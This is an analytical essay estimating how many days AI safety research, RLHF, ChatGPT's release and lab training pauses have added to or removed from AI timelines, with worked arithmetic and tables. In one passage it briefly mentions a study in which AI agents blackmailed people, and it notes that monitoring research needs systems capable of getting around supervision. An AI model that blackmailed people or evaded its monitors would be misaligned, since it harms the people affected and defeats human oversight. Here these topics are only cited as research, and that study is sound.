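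Algorithmic progress is especially hard to hold back. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calculates that if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years. Anson Ho now thinks a faster rate is most likely, with the compute needed falling tenfold a year, which would shorten these times to one year and two years. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, though, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

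A safety team's delays are usually much smaller than these pauses, which makes them easier to make up later. When one lab waits six weeks, chip makers don't cancel a factory and students don't choose a different career. So the argument that everything slows down together, though convincing for a long, worldwide pause, hardly applies to a short delay at a single company.

### Would holding back RLHF have bought time?

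Christiano used the idea of an overhang to defend his own work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt as people realised their mistake. He expected these later effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay.

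A delay can lose most of its benefit even if the field makes up only a minority of the lost days. Christiano thinks the great majority of effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, and an abrupt catch-up would shorten that period. Suppose avoiding RLHF had delayed progress by 40 days early on, and the field had made up 12 of them near the end, a catch-up fraction of 0.3. If a day near the end is worth three early ones, losing those 12 days cancels the value of 36 of the 40 early days gained, or 90 percent of the benefit.

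Conjecture replied that using up an overhang itself advances capabilities. It argued that the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting had greatly slowed progress. It added that drawing out everything current models can do is reckless, because nobody has a good theory of which abilities are safe in which models.

Revealing a hidden ability speeds up AI at the time, as Conjecture says, and an estimate should count that speedup. But Christiano's claim was about what happens later. Much of the acceleration is temporary if other people would have noticed the ability well before the milestone, but most of it lasts if the ability might have stayed hidden until afterwards. Christiano thinks others were bound to develop RLHF, which would make much of its acceleration temporary, but Habryka disputed that it was so inevitable.

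Stein-Perlman gives better reasons to doubt that the field would have caught up fully. Labs learn by doing, so a huge training run will go better if the lab did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Progress also leads to more progress, because better AI speeds up research, brings in revenue and data, and attracts investors and talented staff. ChatGPT brought most of these advantages to the whole industry, and without it the field would have started building them up later. However, frightening abilities can also lead to new regulation or make developers more cautious, so a field that seemed harmless for longer might have faced fewer restrictions when it sped up.

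According to AI Impacts, slowing the spread of ideas clearly doesn't create an overhang, but this is true only of ideas that take a long time to develop. If a safety team had withheld the work on induction heads that helped inspire H3, other researchers would have started on that line of models later, with no stock of unused progress to draw on. Keeping an idea secret does create an overhang when the idea is a trick that works immediately on existing models. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, spread slowly, and meanwhile existing models had an ability that almost nobody was using.

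RLHF is somewhere between these cases. Developers could apply it to models they already had, but they needed months to collect ratings and get the training to work. The investment that followed ChatGPT would also have taken years to turn into chips and data centres. A catch-up fraction of about 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for avoiding RLHF, though the evidence doesn't rule out 0.2 or 0.8.

### Is late time worth more than early time?

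A 10-day delay in 2018 and a 10-day delay just before AI becomes dangerous shift the date equally, but they may not be equally useful. Christiano has argued that making the world realise a week sooner what AI could do did no major harm, partly because so little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018.

*Against racing to AGI* explains that stronger systems can help safety researchers in two ways. The systems can do some of the research, and researchers can study them directly instead of guessing whether results from weaker models will carry over. Christiano, for example, had expected a method called debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start giving interesting results with a small version of GPT-3, but found that it needed models about a hundred times larger.

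Belrose thinks that alignment researchers achieved very little before GPT-3, when they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and that their mostly theoretical work may have spread misleading ideas. A pause would at least partly bring back those conditions. But a pause in 2026 would leave researchers with far better models than they had in 2019, so the comparison is weaker now than when Belrose made it.

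Lifland and colleagues also think time is much more valuable late in the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, because the danger of moving too fast is greatest then and the AI systems are smart enough to help with alignment and government. If these systems made safety research three times as productive, a late day would be worth three early ones. This is one reason they prefer rules that slow progress most near the end over a fixed limit on research compute, which adds most of its time while AI is less capable.

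Time late in AI development may be harder to get, however. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that companies will find it harder to stop when their systems can do most people's jobs, because continuing will be so profitable. AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up capability research, and probably by more, since capability gains are easier to measure than safety gains. A lab that plans to build up a lead and spend it on safety at the last minute will face intense pressure to convince itself that it can keep going. Dickens does think public opinion could make a late pause easier, since people already dislike AI and will probably dislike it more if it takes their jobs.

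In *AI pause*, Katja Grace questions another reason for waiting, the idea that the world has limited "pausing credit" and should save it for when it matters most. Lifland and colleagues suggest the opposite may be true, because pausing early sets a precedent and gives governments practice. A government that waits for agreement that AI has become dangerous may also act only after AI has passed even more dangerous milestones.

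Some useful work depends more on elapsed time than on AI. Legislatures need time to debate and rival countries need time to negotiate, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that nobody can speed up these processes arbitrarily. For such work, a month now is worth at least as much as a month later.

Carlsmith expects the first few years of any extra time to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He reports that Nick Bostrom, considering only the interests of people alive today, concludes that a slowdown of a few years is the most that would usually benefit them, because people keep dying of other causes while they wait for safe superintelligence to extend their lives. Carlsmith, who gives much more weight to future generations, estimates that another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1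 and 1 percentage points. Both analyses imply that the value of a delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

It isn't obvious which months still count as early. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave median forecasts for fully automated coding that ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some of them thought aggressively slowing AI immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good. If the forecasts closer to 2027 are right, a technique that speeds up AI today uses up time that is much more valuable than the time RLHF used up in 2019.

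### How much safety research needs the strongest models

If safety research needs frontier models to advance, slowing those models slows safety research too. A 2026 analysis tested this claim on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged how much each contribution's main result depended on access to frontier capabilities. It scored 477 of them and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

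A paper that used a frontier model didn't necessarily count as depending on one. For example, a study of whether AI agents would blackmail people included some of the best models of 2025, but weaker models showed the same behaviour, so the classifier labelled stronger models as helpful but not necessary. The analysis counted a paper as highly cited if it had at least 45.8 citations per year since publication, which put it in the top quarter.

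| What the main result required | All 477 contributions | 96 highly cited papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but were not necessary | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier capabilities or access were necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Frontier models were necessary for only 13 contributions, but 7 of these were highly cited. All 43 contributions on theory fell into the least dependent group, as did 86.5 percent of those on interpretability. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the highest share that needed frontier models, at 8.9 percent, probably because supervision can't be tested well on a system too weak to get around it.

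Among papers involving frontier labs, 6.1 percent needed frontier models, compared with 1.1 percent of other papers. This only slightly supports the argument that safety researchers need to work inside the labs, because the comparison rests on nine papers against three, and nearly half of the labs' own papers didn't need stronger models.

The classifications are approximate. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed with five, and the other five differed by one level on the four-point scale. Even with instructions that favoured finding dependence, the classifier put only 5 percent of a sample of 100 in the frontier-dependent group. The dataset leaves out unpublished work inside labs, where dependence on frontier models is probably most common.

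The analyst warns that the results only describe what researchers published and don't estimate the causal effect of progress in capabilities. A contribution that didn't need frontier models might still have come sooner, or been more convincing, with better models. Citations are also a weak measure of importance, and papers on famous new models may attract more of them for reasons unrelated to quality.

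The analysis also didn't directly measure what Christiano claimed, because it compared each contribution with the frontier at the time, and the frontier kept moving. A 2024 paper that used Meta's Llama 2 counts as not needing a frontier model, but nobody could have written it in 2019, when no model that good existed. Before 2023, 88 percent of contributions needed no model or only models behind the frontier. In 2023 the share fell to about 61 percent, perhaps because capable chatbots had become available. The results are therefore good evidence that safety researchers would have plenty to do if labs stopped building stronger models today, but much weaker evidence against the view that later research is more productive because researchers have better models.

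### When people agree on the date shift but not on its value

The table compares two safety teams, using invented numbers. The first speeds up the field by 10 days with its early research but later persuades labs to wait 7 days before using their most dangerous models. The second persuades labs to hold back a useful technique, which slows the field by 30 days, but the field makes up 20 of those days in a rush near the end. The last two columns show the value of the extra time, using one early day as the unit.

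| Team | Early days gained or lost | Late days gained or lost | Milestone arrives | Value if all days are equal | Value if a late day is worth three early ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeds up early research, wins a late wait | −10 | +7 | 3 days earlier | −3 | +11 |
| Holds back a technique | +30 | −20 | 10 days later | +10 | −30 |

If early and late days are worth the same, the team that speeds up AI does harm and the team that slows it down does good. If a late day is worth three early ones, both judgements reverse. Each judgement changes at a ratio of about one and a half, which is well within the range reasonable people defend.

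When an early delay is followed by a late catch-up, the calculation fits in one line:

value = (1 − w × catch-up fraction) × initial delay,

where w is the number of early days that one late day is worth. If w is 2, an early delay does harm overall once the field makes up more than half of it. If w is 1, even a delay that the field makes up almost entirely does a little good.

Halt advocates who think safety research achieves almost nothing at any level of capability would probably choose a low value for w, because better models would add little to that research. But some might choose a high value because governments may be more willing to stop AI once they have seen what it can do. Christiano's view that most effective safety work will happen near the end also implies a high value. Someone who agrees with him could accept that RLHF made AI arrive sooner and still think that avoiding RLHF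 would have been a bad trade.

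## Combining the parts and comparing published estimates

Published guesses about how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of safety researchers and their techniques range from a few days to nearly four months. Both ends of the range could be right, because the lowest guess is about one person's research and the highest is about the release of ChatGPT, which was a product decision.

| Who gave it | What it measures | Estimate |
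| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days earlier |
| Christiano | OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, compared with not releasing it | 1 to 4 weeks earlier |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect through investment and racing between companies | 8 to 16 weeks earlier |
| A commenter on interpretability research | Norms about what researchers publish | Capability research about 10% faster or slower |
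| AI Futures Project | Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days later |
| AI Futures Project | Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks later, for fully automated AI research |

Adding up the accelerations and subtracting the delays would be a mistake, because Christiano and Habryka gave averages, while the AI Futures Project's figures are medians. Christiano and Habryka were also guessing in 2023 about the arrival of powerful AI in general, whereas Lifland reports a forecasting model's results for particular milestones.

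People writing since 2025 have put numbers on delays much more readily than on accelerations. Carlsmith weighs Anthropic's acceleration of AI against the good the company does without estimating either, and Amodei doesn't say how much "being ahead" accelerates the field. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* says that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic "probably did significantly shorten timelines", but gives no number. A delay is easier to model because a company announces when it starts and roughly how long it will last. Estimating an acceleration requires judging what other people would have done otherwise.

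### Christiano's guess about himself

Christiano's estimate of his own effect is in a footnote that he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after publishing it. He "wildly" guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps cut the time to powerful AI by a few days. If a few tenths means 0.3 percent, four years of it comes to

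0.003 × 4 × 365 ≈ 4.4 days.

Values from 0.2 to 0.5 percent give 3 to 7 days, so his two guesses agree. This only weakly supports either guess, since he may well have derived one from the other.

He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top 10. If each of the top 100 had added 0.3 percent, together they would have added about 30 percent, which is believable for the leading people in a field. Individual effects don't have to sum exactly to the combined effect, but 3 percent each would have come to 300 percent, which is much harder to believe.

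In the footnote, Christiano doesn't say whether he was comparing against a world in which his job was empty, filled by someone else, or filled by himself doing something different. His figure also covers his part in training early language models, so it is not an estimate for RLHF alone, although it is easy to quote as one.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka and Christiano's argument about ChatGPT is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much an event shifted AI timelines. It starts from $10 billion of extra investment, a figure they eventually agreed was plausible. That would be a 2 to 5 percent increase in annual AI investment, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion. Christiano had at first doubted that ChatGPT raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, since GPT-4, the coding model Codex and the image generator DALL-E also accounted for much of the company's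 value.

Habryka had a second argument for the $10 billion. He guessed that AI investment differs by about 50 percent between good and bad years, and that half of this difference depends on how well products do. Successful products would then account for swings of $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion for ChatGPT would be 8 to 20 percent of that. He thought this share was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product of recent years, and said even 40 percent wouldn't be crazy.

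Another commenter thought the total was too high. A large technology company that invested $50 billion a year in AI, paid people $300,000 each and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary would employ about 55,000 people on AI, but such a company had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups makes $150 billion, which an extra $10 billion would increase by about 7 percent rather than 2 to 5 percent.

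The next step is to convert extra investment into time saved. Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2 to 5 percent would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The square-root rule that Parrack's figures suggested for computing power gives similar answers. Research would go 1 to 2.5 percent faster, bringing AGI forward by 4 to 9 days if the extra money lasts one year and 7 to 18 days if it lasts two. But the rule is for computing power, and investors' money also pays for salaries, advertising and other expenses.

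Christiano's final estimate, allowing for everything he could think of, was one to four weeks. Habryka's was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would be aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful per dollar. He then allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. The table's figures for racing and other effects are each man's total minus the earlier steps.

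| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| As a share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Shift if it were ordinary AI investment | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Multiplier for money aimed at AGI | none | 3–5 |
| Shift after the multiplier | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks |
| Racing and other effects | 0–2 weeks | 5–6 weeks |
| Total | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

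The final gap comes entirely from the multiplier and the allowance for racing, not from the $10 billion that Habryka and Christiano argued about most. Without the multiplier, Habryka's total would fall to 6 to 8 weeks. Without the allowance for racing, it would be 3 to 10 weeks, which overlaps with Christiano's range.

A small probability is enough to produce the allowance. A one-in-ten chance that ChatGPT started a race that brought AGI forward by a year would add 5.2 weeks to the average shift. Habryka didn't give a probability or size for this effect, and it would be very hard to show that either one in ten or one in fifty was wrong.

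Racing may also have slowed AI in some ways, depending on how it affected regulation. Habryka worried that with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI, governments would find it harder to regulate. A commenter replied that huge companies often welcome regulation that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and that a sudden run of breakthroughs might frighten the public into supporting it. Regulation that slowed AI would offset some of the weeks by which racing sped it up.

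Christiano suggested instead estimating how much investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. GPT-4, which he thought would have had much the same effect on the public, came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If the early excitement made the field 10 percent faster over those days, the gain was about 10 days, well inside his range. For a gain of eight weeks, the field would have had to move 54 percent faster. Habryka's estimate therefore makes sense only if GPT-4 would not have had the same effect by itself, or if the race that ChatGPT started was worse than the one GPT-4 would have started later.

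### How much of that belongs to RLHF

Neither total is an estimate of a safety team's effect, because most of the people who decided to build and release ChatGPT were not doing safety research. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. On his figures, RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning would have worked about as well as RLHF, but he didn't put a number on RLHF's share. A tenth would fit what he wrote, and a tenth of one to four weeks is 0.7 to 2.8 days. With that share, the two men differ by a factor of 4 to 8 about ChatGPT and 20 to 40 about RLHF. Whether a lab could have managed without RLHF therefore affects the answer about as much as the whole investment calculation does.

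Habryka's figure also depends on the rediscovery lag. If others would have caught up on RLHF within three months, the field would have had to run 31 to 62 percent faster during those months to gain 28 to 56 days. With a lag of two years, 4 to 8 percent would be enough. That is still well above the 2 percent assumed earlier for RLHF, but someone who believes ChatGPT set off a race could defend it.

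### Counting heads

Headcount gives a rough estimate that doesn't depend on the details of any technique. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano argued that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI went faster. In his essay on RLHF, he added that safety researchers aren't trying to speed up AI, and that each extra person adds less when many already work on the same problems.

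Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has 20,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers at labs, and that each safety researcher accidentally adds a tenth as much capability as a capability researcher does. The safety researchers make the field faster by

(1,000 × 0.1) / 20,000 = 0.5 percent,

or 1.8 days a year. If the same 1,000 people do two-thirds of the world's safety research, removing them for a year would cost up to 243 days of safety progress. The loss would be smaller in practice, because diminishing returns apply to safety research too.

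A commenter in the same session objected that if people worried about AI are broadly right, they probably also understand some things about its development that other researchers get wrong, so they could contribute as much as a much larger group. The scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 fits this argument, since Amodei and his colleagues saw early how far larger models would go. If safety researchers had ten times the effect expected from their headcount, the 1.8 days would become 18.

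Christiano's estimate of his own effect also fits poorly with the headcount argument. If AI had 10,000 researchers when he was at OpenAI and they all contributed equally, each would have accelerated progress by about 0.01 percent. He guessed 0.3 percent for himself, about 30 times as much, while working on safety. He does say that details can overturn the argument in particular cases, and his may be one of them.

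Safety researchers' advantage in seeing further than other researchers has probably shrunk. In 2018 few people in machine learning expected AGI soon, but many staff at frontier labs now do, so one more safety researcher who expects it adds less that is new. Critics reply that people can accept AGI as a possibility without working out what to build next, and that those who think hard about AI's dangers still do an unusual amount of that work.

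Christiano allowed for one exception in 2021. He said the trade would look worse if alignment work wasn't really helping, but that he would then have more important reasons not to do it. Many halt advocates believe alignment work isn't really helping, so they see almost no benefit to offset the 1.8 days.

### The 10 percent guess about publishing

In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capability research by about 10 percent. The commenter thought this could change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percent, depending on how likely extinction was to begin with. The other person in the exchange agreed that norms could have a substantial effect, but thought the proposed ones would slow interpretability too much to be worthwhile. That person also argued that almost no individual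 has a substantial effect on capabilities.

Ten percent is a rate, so comparing it with the other estimates requires a duration. It comes to about 36 days over one year and half a year over five years. Another participant would have accepted six months in five years, also 10 percent, in exchange for good interpretability tools, but this was not a prediction.

Neither figure is based on data, and 10 percent looks high for interpretability alone, given how few capability gains it had produced. That guess also covered the behaviour of a whole research community. If lab safety teams accounted for a twentieth of the effect, their publications would change the speed of capability research by 0.5 percent, or 1.8 days a year.

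### A worked example

The following example uses illustrative inputs to combine the routes into one estimate. It compares all frontier labs with the same labs without their safety teams, from the early work on RLHF until AI can fully automate AI research.

Techniques bring the milestone forward by 2 to 60 days. The low end is close to the earlier result for RLHF with a three-month rediscovery lag, and the high end is slightly more than half of Habryka's 16 weeks. The range includes ideas that capability researchers pick up from safety papers, because the one well-documented case came to less than a day.

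Safety teams bring AI progress forward by an estimated 0 to 30 days through the people and money they attract to labs. The effect would be zero if the labs could have hired the same engineers and raised the same money without a reputation for safety. The range excludes Amodei's scaling of language models at OpenAI, on the grounds that this was capability work by people with safety jobs. Including it would require a much higher upper limit, since the earlier calculation put its effect at about 55 days.

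Delays push the milestone back by 3 to 30 days. One training delay like Anthropic's would account for the low end. The high end is close to the earlier total of four weeks for a careful lab and assumes all the leading labs are that careful.

The largest possible acceleration combines the high figures for techniques and people with the low figure for delays:

60 + 30 − 3 = 87 days earlier.

The largest possible delay combines the opposite extremes:

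2 + 0 − 30 = −28, or 28 days later.

Changing one input at a time from its middle value (15 days for techniques, 5 for people and 10 for delays) shows which input matters most. With all three at their middle values, the milestone comes 10 days earlier.

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Techniques (2 to 60 days) | 3 days later | 55 days earlier | 58 days |
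| People (0 to 30 days) | 5 days earlier | 35 days earlier | 30 days |
| Delays (3 to 30 days) | 17 days earlier | 10 days later | 27 days |

Uncertainty about techniques affects the estimate about twice as much as uncertainty about either people or delays. Better evidence on how soon others would have found the same techniques would therefore improve the estimate more than a better model of Anthropic's next pause. Techniques and delays are the only parts that can each change whether safety teams speed up or slow down AI progress overall.

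The extremes of 87 and 28 days are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be extreme at once. If the inputs were unrelated and each one's low, middle and high values were equally likely, the milestone would arrive earlier in 20 of the 27 combinations and later in 7, with an average of 23 days earlier. That average is more than double the 10 days from the middle values because the high figure for techniques is so far above the others. Reporting only a middle case will understate the average whenever one input has a long tail like this.

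The inputs are probably also correlated. A lab whose safety team can win long delays is likely to attract engineers who care about safety, so a large slowdown from delays may come with a large speedup from hiring. These effects would partly cancel out, making both extremes even less likely.

Suppose the field later makes up half of every delay. The middle value for delays drops from 10 days to 5, and the middle result moves from 10 days earlier to 15 days earlier. The full range becomes 13 days later to 88.5 days earlier, and changing any one input no longer turns the result into a delay. On these numbers, the teams almost certainly speed AI up.

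But this treats delays and accelerations unequally. Christiano thinks slower progress later also cancels much of an acceleration, and applying a catch-up fraction of one half to techniques and people as well would leave every part halved. The middle result would then be 5 days earlier, the range would be 14 days later to 43.5 days earlier, and 7 of the 27 combinations would be delays again. Halving the low end of the delays also counts catch-up twice, because that figure is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of 2 to 3 days, which already includes catch-up.

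In all of these results, safety teams seem to have gained or lost far less time than some people think is needed. Lifland, for example, writes that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown.

### Checking someone else's estimate

The first thing to check in an estimate is its baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks compares OpenAI releasing ChatGPT with OpenAI not releasing it, but someone else might have released a similar chatbot soon afterwards anyway. If an author doesn't describe the alternative, the estimate could be off by a factor of ten even if the arithmetic is correct.

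Adding the published estimates can easily count the same work twice because they overlap. Christiano's estimate of a few days includes his work on RLHF, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks includes RLHF's effect on ChatGPT. Habryka's calculation may also count the effect of racing twice. He multiplied the investment by three to five because it was aimed at AGI, then added weeks for racing, but Google and Microsoft may have aimed their money at AGI because they were racing.

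Delays can overlap in the same way. As a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out, Anthropic announced its training delay together with the transfer of researchers to safety. Adding separate estimates for the two would probably overstate their combined effect, because Anthropic loses less by lending its pretraining staff to another team while its next pretraining run is on hold.

An estimate can also leave out a whole route by which safety researchers affect AI progress. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did more for AI investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If so, an estimate that covers only RLHF omits what may be the larger effect of safety-minded researchers. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* raises two more inputs that most estimates ignore: how much a lab's research leaks to its rivals, and how many rivals are seriously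 trying to automate AI research. It suggests that Anthropic may leak fairly little, since the company doesn't seem to have revealed much about reasoning models until OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the approach public.

Estimates in days leave out some harms. In the 2021 session, someone asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and explain how. He listed five possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible. He put crowding out better researchers first, providing social cover for irresponsible projects third, and hastening the arrival of dangerous AI last, though Habryka would presumably have ordered them differently.

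It also helps to know what the author stands to gain. Carlsmith judged Anthropic good for the world on balance when he was about to join it. A reader objected to his taking shares in the company. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares probably biased them very little compared with having friends at the company and a stable, high-status job.

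Critics also have friends and reputations to protect. Habryka had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success, and a large effect from ChatGPT would prove him right. The AI Futures Project wants much stronger measures than a six-week delay, and a result of 2 to 3 days supports its case, although Lifland volunteered that the model's estimate was probably a little too low. Christiano was estimating the side effects of his own work. Admissions against an author's interest deserve more weight, so Amodei's concession that leading companies accelerate the field is better evidence than his view that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy.
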